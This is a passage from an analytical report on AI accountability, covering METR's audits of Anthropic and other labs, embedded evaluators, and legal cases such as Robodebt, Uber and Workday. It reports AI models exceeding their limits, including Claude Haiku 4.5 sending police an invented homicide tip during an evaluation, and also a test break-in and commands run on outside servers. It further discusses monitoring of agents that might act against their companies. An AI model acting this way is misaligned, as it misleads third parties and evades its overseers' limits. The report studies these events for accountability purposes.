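The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When METR reviewed that model in March, it took some comfort from the lack of major incidents since release. Its statement was about public use, so the January incident doesn't contradict it, and one break-in during a test doesn't make a catastrophe likely. But METR didn't know about the incident when it judged the model, and it couldn't have learned of it from an unredacted report, because Anthropic hadn't found it yet.

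The August report also contains an example of missing oversight inside the company. Unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources while nobody was monitoring them, an instance covered in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. An auditor who wants to know how often a safeguard was working needs the logs as well as the policy.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's November work comes closest to what advocates of deeper access want. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. If models help to build their successors faster and faster, the company's abilities could outgrow its safeguards before outsiders notice.

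*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff and studied data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models.

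Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access was better than METR had expected and included scores for unreleased models. However, Anthropic could turn down particular requests. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic didn't offer them, so the team relied on the company's records and on what its staff told them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. The public part of their evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, and it was not sure why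 the figures differed. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it admitted the figure was subjective. Its access probably helped more with this estimate than with measuring the speed itself, because METR could rule out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause and hear from staff about other possible causes, such as hiring. METR also learned of informal polls in which employees said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but it treated these as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait weeks for a training run to finish.

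METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. It had also written that the factor might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was accurate as a central estimate, but most readers would have taken it to mean a lower figure.

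On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

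### What the public could not see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, although some were hard even to describe without revealing confidential information.

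Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's argument is stronger than an ordinary claim of trade secrecy, because METR was investigating the danger of AI research going too fast, and publishing a method that speeds it up could add to that danger.

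But withholding evidence for these reasons tends to hide what matters most. Ordinary benchmark scores are usually safe to publish, whereas details of how AI speeds up research are both alarming and useful to rivals. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and METR said they had to do so "much more than would be ideal".

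Anthropic had more power over the earlier October review and could have blocked it altogether, but it redacted nothing, most likely because that review contained few secrets. Deeper access gives an auditor more evidence that the company wants to keep private, so a better-informed audit can be harder for everyone else to check.

There are ways to check the auditor without publishing everything. A second team could study the same private evidence and reach its own conclusion before reading METR's. Mowshowitz suggests Congress subpoena the full assessment. Anthropic could also agree to release the redacted material after, say, 18 months, when much of it would no longer help a competitor.

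### The dispute over embedded evaluators

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026 would check a company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic began to give a METR team this kind of access the following month. In a Japanese news report, Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) described a team of six with company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of the team's risk analysis. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety. It hoped evaluators could come to understand its systems as well as it did and then tell the public their conclusions. It was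 also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No." Gyges wrote it a month before Anthropic announced the details, but most of the objections still apply. Bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

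Gyges argues that METR's funding isn't fully independent either. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which are worth money. It has also received a $10 million grant from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR. Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. The tokens and the grant don't clearly breach that standard, but an auditor of company accounts would face stricter rules.

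The comparison with bank supervisors is the weakest part of Amodei's case. METR can publish an unfavourable finding, but it can't order anyone to act on it, so Anthropic would decide how to respond if METR found that the risk was high. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that its latest scaling policy had dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

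It is harder to say whether friendship or funding has influenced METR's verdicts. The October review is some evidence that they haven't, since it severely criticised Anthropic's report when Anthropic could have blocked its publication. The November finding is a poorer test of independence because Anthropic had less reason to dislike it. Amodei had already warned that AI was speeding up AI research, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

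The friendships that worried Chiodo and Edwards would take time to form, so a few months of embedding can't show whether such friendships make evaluators more lenient. A company that rotated its evaluators could compare newcomers' findings with those of evaluators who had been there for a year.

Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" safety, because companies make few claims precise enough to verify. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Scientists could then form their own views, other companies could learn what works, and everyone could tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

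She cites METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as fairly close to her ideal. METR published its methods, though not its code or prompts. The November assessment came six weeks after her essay and fell well short of that ideal. In it, METR resorted to telling readers which conclusions depended on evidence they couldn't see. That is much better than saying nothing, but it doesn't let anyone else check the reasoning.

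### Reviews at OpenAI, Google and Meta

Other companies have accepted outside reviews. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025 (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025). It later tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release as well, and by then it was planning to assess whole companies as well as single models.

METR tried auditing with deeper access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might act against them. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a collection of METR's posts, the companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR might disclose, but none had editorial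 control. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The pilot suggests that heavy redaction isn't inevitable, although METR spent only a month on four companies. Because METR asked all four the same questions, readers can notice if one gives much less information than the others, which a review of a single company doesn't allow.

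OpenAI went further on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. It can choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the insides of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an outside assessment.

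Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether models could secretly act against the company and whether the company would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If an engineer told Apollo about a serious problem, Apollo might therefore have to leave it out, which reduces the value of the access to people that Chiodo recommended. Apollo could at least say that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

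OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz accepts that this may be true but notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had separately pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. He welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of that pledge.

### Whether access changed METR's conclusions

METR agreed that the risk was low however much it saw. It may have been right each time, or it may have been too lenient. But the reviews suggest that its verdict stayed the same because it relied heavily on the models' limited abilities and, in the spring, on the lack of visible disasters. Outsiders could observe much of this without special access.

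Access had more effect on METR's view of particular claims. It helped METR judge the staff survey, lowered its opinion of the monitoring and revealed that Anthropic's private estimate of its speed-up was close to twofold. In each case the company looked somewhat worse than in its own public account. If this pattern continues, people who read only public risk reports should assume the details are less reassuring than they appear.

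The effect of deeper access on the headline estimate of a twofold speed-up is less clear. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which suggests the evidence changed their minds. He was not surprised, because Anthropic had already published estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 in documents accompanying its models. The scores of unreleased models helped raise the estimate to 1.9. That increase is small compared with METR's range of uncertainty, so a careful outsider could have come fairly close to the same estimate.

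The five reviews can't show whether deeper access corrects auditors' judgement, because the models also became more capable between reviews, METR examined different dangers, and the rules on publication changed. The May and November reviews are the most alike, since both dealt with automated research, but they covered different models. METR might have become more worried in November even if its access had been no deeper than in May.

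### A record that would settle it

In a fairer test, three teams would answer the same question about the same model. One team would read only the public risk report, a second would read the private version, and a third would work inside the company. Each would write down its conclusions before hearing from the others. In a simpler version, a single team would record its view before it received access and again afterwards.

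Somebody would then have to find out who was right, and waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a poor test. Suppose METR estimates the risk of catastrophe in each of five periods at 1%, when it is really 10%. There is still a 59% chance that all five will pass without a catastrophe, compared with 95% if METR is right. Five periods without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of the quality of METR's judgement.

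Auditors could instead make predictions that can be checked within months. They might estimate the chance that the company's logs contain a serious incident it hasn't disclosed, or that its monitors will catch at least nine in ten planted examples of misbehaviour. A standard way to score such predictions is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an undisclosed incident comes to light, an auditor who gave it a 10% chance scores 0.9², or 0.81, while one who gave it 40% scores 0.36. Over 50 or 100 predictions, the average scores would show whether auditors with more access judged better. In March 2026, Anthropic's test records held an undisclosed break-in, so an auditor who had confidently predicted there was none would have scored badly.

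Companies could also plant faults, such as a disabled monitor or a wrong figure in a survey. If readers of the private report found 6 of 20 faults and embedded evaluators found 15, access would have a measurable benefit. The scorers should also count false alarms, or an evaluator could score well by objecting to everything. But planted faults only test for problems somebody has already thought of.

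A body independent of both the company and the evaluator should keep the predictions sealed until the answers are known. Otherwise the company could redact an unfavourable prediction along with the evidence behind it, or the evaluator could leave out the predictions it got wrong.

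## Can someone be made to answer after harm? The evidence from courts and inquiries

METR can publish a finding that embarrasses Anthropic, but it can't order the company to hand over documents or compensate anyone it has harmed. A court can do both, and a public inquiry can usually get the documents. Courts and inquiries also deal with harm that has already happened, so they don't have to predict whether a system might go wrong. Accountability for AI should therefore be more likely to work here than anywhere else. In most of the cases below, someone did eventually have to answer for the harm, but often only years after the first warnings, and it wasn't always the person or organization with the most control.

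### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme that accused people on benefits of having been overpaid. According to APO's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a catalogue summary of the official inquiry, the Department of Human Services developed the idea and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015. The department also ran the scheme, so the same body built and used it.

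The scheme involved no machine learning. Its error came from a method known as income averaging. A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year, so the department divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

Suppose someone spends 13 fortnights out of work, correctly reports no earnings and receives benefits. They then find a job and earn $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or $26,000. Averaging spreads this across the year as $1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of the first 13 fortnights and issues a debt of $5,850, although the person owes nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people whose income hardly changes, which is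 unusual among people who need benefits for part of a year. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The recipients then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as Mortgage Business reported. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

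The government had plenty of warning. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. Whiteford raised the problem in 2017, and told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that". In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. Other tribunal members reached similar conclusions, but the scheme continued.

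The Robodebt scheme could continue because the tribunal could cancel the debt of a person who appealed but couldn't forbid the method that produced it. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department avoided a public ruling by not appealing when it lost. If 1,000 people receive false debts and ten appeal and win, an agency that behaves this way can still pursue the other 990. The watchdogs did little better, and the inquiry criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, as barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) records, though it found that officials had misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

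A court case led the government to stop raising debts from averaging alone. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that the debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful. A class action followed, and under the settlement the government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid $112 million in compensation, about $280 each if 400,000 people share it equally. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million, or roughly $1,200 each on the same basis.

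The explanation for Robodebt took longer than the refunds. In August 2022, a new government set up a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, led by the judge Catherine Holmes. The commission received over 958,000 documents from the government and heard from 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). When Holmes finished in July 2023, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted her conclusion that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

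Holmes named people as well as departments. She found that Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the law needed changing. He rejected the finding. According to The Standard's *Key findings of the robodebt inquiry*, she also used a sealed chapter to refer some people for possible civil or criminal action, and recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decisions. In September 2024 the public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. It could penalise only those still in the service. The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

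The people harmed got their money back and, eventually, an unusually full account of what had happened. The main consequence for those in charge was damage to their reputations, and many had already left their jobs.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority also built and ran its own system, which harmed parents who received a childcare allowance. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to give each application a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no explanation for a high score. Until 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

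A bad risk score led to a check, but the rules that applied after the check caused most of the financial damage. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000 a year, of which the state paid €10,000 and the parents had to pay €2,000. If the parents could prove that they had paid only €1,900, the tax authority demanded the whole €10,000 back, rather than the missing €100. Over three years, a shortfall of €100 a year could become a debt of €30,000, and officials often refused payment plans to parents they suspected of fraud. A fair risk score would have spread these demands more evenly among Dutch and foreign parents, but it would not have made them smaller.

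The model did not select all the victims. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped the allowances of every parent who used them. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in one such case and called for compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but her superiors set the memo aside.

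The courts were part of the problem here. Parents appealed, but for years the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted that the law required the all-or-nothing demands. It changed its position in October 2019 and later acknowledged its share of the blame. Parents who asked for their files sometimes received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the judges.

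The cabinet resigned over the committee's findings in January 2021. This was about the most serious political consequence possible, but an election was only two months away, and Mark Rutte won it and stayed on as prime minister. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case, partly because the tax authority, as part of the state, was immune from prosecution. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which moved public money from one part of the state to another. The government offered at least €30,000 to each recognised victim and has recognised around 40,000 parents, many of whom waited years for a decision.

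The problem of many hands can arise without a long chain of companies, as it did in Australia and the Netherlands. Each scandal centred on one agency with a legal duty to pay people correctly. Inside the government, each official, minister or judge could assume that somebody else had checked the law.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had developed the driving system, fitted it to a Volvo and hired Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if it failed.

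The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian, Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 100 metres away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and the classification changed several times. With each change, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

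The system detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking by one second to avoid needless hard stops, and at about 43 miles an hour a car covers 19 metres in that time. The system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber also kept Volvo's own automatic braking switched off while the Uber system was driving. After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software, which began to brake about four seconds before impact.

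Vasquez was looking down. The NTSB found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, though her lawyers said she had only been listening to it. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it also asked why Uber had relied on her attention. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, and months before the crash Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could check on operators by watching video from inside the cars, but rarely did. Its self-driving division had no safety manager responsible for assessing risks. The NTSB blamed these failings on Uber's inadequate safety culture and criticised Arizona for weak oversight of the tests.

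Uber's managers had also received a warning. *The Uber Whistleblower's Email* (The Information, 2018) reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving division, had emailed executives days before the crash to complain about unsafe driving and poorly supervised operators.

In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber and gave little explanation, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, on undisclosed terms.

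Vasquez's case is close to what Elish called a moral crumple zone, except that Elish's operators had little control over the failure, while Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. But her guilt doesn't explain why she alone faced charges. The NTSB's investigators, who had studied Uber's decisions most closely, had no power to punish anyone, and US law bars the agency's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. That rule encourages companies to be frank with safety investigators, which has probably saved lives in aviation. It also means that a court deciding the family's damages couldn't consider the best account of who was responsible.

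### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a dispute over a modest sum. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused Moffatt's request for a refund.

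The customer had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used misleading words, and the company offered him a $200 coupon, which he declined. The airline argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

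Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. The whole affair took about 15 months. Moffatt didn't need to know who had built the chatbot or why it gave a wrong answer, because the airline had a duty to take reasonable care that the information it gave customers was accurate, whether it came from a person or a chatbot. This also limits the case as an example of accountability. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Moffatt got his money without learning why it had misled him. The decision doesn't bind other courts, though lawyers cite it often.

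### Mobley v. Workday

In Moffatt's case, the company that used the system had to answer for it. Derek Mobley is trying to hold a developer responsible: Workday, which sells software that many employers use to handle job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He says Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

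Workday's main defence is that employers make the decisions. In July 2024 federal judge Rita Lin allowed the case to go ahead on the theory that Workday might be the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it part of the job of screening and rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet that filters applicants as an employer instructs would not be an agent. But if software that recommends some candidates and rejects others could never be an agent, employers could pass their decisions to a vendor and leave applicants with nobody to sue.

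On 16 May 2025, the judge let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, in an *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explained that because the certification was preliminary, Workday could still argue after seeing the evidence that these people's situations were too different. More than 15,000 applicants joined the claim.

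The age claim rests on disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than another even if nobody intended it to. Workday argued that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts had agreed with that reading in other cases, but the judge in this case rejected it. In the latest ruling, reported on 6 July 2026, she refused to let Workday take the question straight to a higher court, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of reports on the case.

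Two rulings from June matter more for accountability. On 22 June the judge allowed the claims under California law to proceed. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explained that, under that law, a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, even if the employer would not be. One of the applicants, who has survived cancer, alleges that the software can infer a disability from gaps in employment. This allegation closely resembles the invented bookkeeper's complaint, and it can proceed, though nobody has yet proved it.

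The other ruling favored Workday. According to Law360, the court held that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, so Workday doesn't have to hand it over. A company that tests its tools under its lawyers' direction may therefore be able to learn about a problem without giving applicants the evidence. One argument for this protection is that companies might test less if every result could be used against them. But without the data, the applicants have to work out for themselves what Workday may already know.

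In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group of job applicants suing it for age discrimination and to refuse the applicants' request for nationwide classes, which it said would include millions of people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). To belong to the age group, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Applicants normally have no way of knowing, because employers switch the features on and off without saying so. Workday also says that the data disclosed so far contains no ages, so the applicants' expert could not analyse age.

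One of Workday's arguments is weaker than it looks, since it relies on accounts from people who joined the case because employers had rejected them. The company points out that these applicants described the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Almost any group of rejected applicants would describe rejections by both kinds of employer, whether or not the software was biased. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all older and younger applicants at each kind of employer.

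The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate, and the applicants have received nothing. If the judge breaks up the groups, each applicant could still sue alone, but few could afford an expert on hiring software for a case about one lost job.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic was both developer and deployer when one of its models misled the police. At about 11:30 pm on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Nobody had asked it to contact the police. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company had told the model never to log in, enter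 personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. The tip went to spam and no detective saw it.

Anthropic found the false homicide tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and that the police found the entry in their records only after that. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic published its account on 9 October.

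Anthropic described the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), alongside other cases such as models running commands on outside servers through a software flaw. It judged that all of them had minimal real-world impact. The company did not name the organisations involved because they had asked it not to and because it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public knows which police force received the tip because the force issued a statement. The force's officials also met Anthropic representatives, according to Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

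Anthropic seems to have had no clear legal duty to report the tip. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the term mainly covers events that kill or injure someone or point to a catastrophic risk. A message in a spam folder almost certainly doesn't qualify. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offence, which fairly describes what the model did. But the crime requires a person who knows they have no information, and nobody at Anthropic knew the tip existed.

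A civil claim would need someone who had suffered a loss. If a detective had read the tip and stopped an innocent man on that street, the man might have had a case against Anthropic, and the company's logs would have helped him prove it. With no such claimant, Anthropic decided for itself what to do. Bot Mutiny reported that the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that it also began changing its training, briefed the White House and notified each government agency affected.

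For more than a week, nobody could find the operator of the OpenClaw agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. In this case, the operator was known once Anthropic came forward. If the company had kept quiet, the police would probably never have known that an AI model wrote the tip. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing a good deal in the same report that nobody could have forced it to reveal, but it is still uncomfortable that the police depend on the sender to tell them a tip came from an AI.

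### New York City's list of AI tools

People in New York City depend on public agencies in much the same way. In 2023 the State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, examined a sample of agencies, including the police and child welfare services, and found the city's oversight of AI "incomplete and ad hoc". City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* reports that when his staff followed up in 2026, the city had only partly carried out his recommendations by April. The city still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use, and it relied on the agencies to report their own.

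The city replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of tools. That is some progress, but the total doesn't show how many tools are missing. An agency that leaves a tool off the list is also unlikely to tell the people affected by it. Robodebt's victims at least received a letter stating a debt, but a parent whom child welfare staff investigated more closely because of a score might never learn that the score existed, and so could not challenge it in court.

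The comptroller also found that the public had no formal way to raise concerns about AI systems. A law passed in 2025 requires a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the agencies' tools and set up a process for complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but by late summer the city had announced little beyond a budget for six posts.

### When responsibility could be fixed

Moffatt won quickly because a company owed him a clear duty, there was a record of what had happened, and a forum had the power to make the company pay. In each of the other cases, at least one of these conditions was missing or came late.

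| Case | Clear duty | Usable records | Forum with power over the right party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes, under welfare law | Yes, but officials kept the legal advice from the public | Not until the Federal Court case in 2019 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes, but the top court sided with the agency until 2019 | Partly; officials blacked out parents' files | Late, through parliament and a change of mind by the court |
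| Uber | Clear for the driver, less so for the company | Yes, to a fraction of a second | Investigators could not punish, and prosecutors charged only the driver |
| Air Canada | Yes | Yes, a screenshot | Yes |
| Workday | In dispute | Incomplete, and partly privileged | Yes, if the applicants can sue as a group |
| Philadelphia tip | No clear duty to report | Yes, in Anthropic's logs | None that clearly applied |

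A lack of technical knowledge explains surprisingly little in these cases. Spotting the flaw in Robodebt took no more maths than dividing by 26, and several people did spot it. In Tempe, investigators reconstructed second by second what the software had done. Workday is the exception, because judging its tools requires data and someone able to analyse it, but the lack of data is at least as big an obstacle as the lack of skill.

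The cases give more support to the view that consequences are missing, although governments and companies did pay, sometimes large sums. The money came from taxpayers or shareholders, and the officials who ignored the warnings had often left their posts by the time anyone judged them. Vasquez, who had the least authority in her case, was the one convicted of a crime. An organisation may still learn from a fine, but fining it is a poor way to hold the person who put the lawyer's memo aside accountable.

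These cases came to light because a victim had a screenshot, a lawyer took up the case or a company searched its logs. They can't show how often a system harms people without their knowing, and the gaps in New York's inventory suggest this could happen quite easily.

The clearest practical lesson is about the forum's power, and comes from Australia's welfare tribunal, which got the law right in March 2017. If the department had then had to either appeal in public or stop averaging for everyone, Robodebt might have ended more than two years earlier.

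## Do wider impact assessments do better? The evidence from trials

Australia's welfare tribunal could act only after people had received false debts. An impact assessment is supposed to catch such problems before a system harms anyone. It can also cover more than the software, so in principle it should find what New York's bias audits miss. The trials so far only modestly support this idea. Wider assessments have produced objections that no test of a model could have produced, but the organisations that commissioned them were mostly free to proceed anyway.

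### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

In 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal broke, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. City officials hoped to prove that an algorithm could do this fairly. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave them several versions of the model and ran the reporters' tests on personal data it couldn't legally share. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives a full account.

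Until then, caseworkers had read every application and passed the suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that investigators could investigate fewer people and find more errors. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

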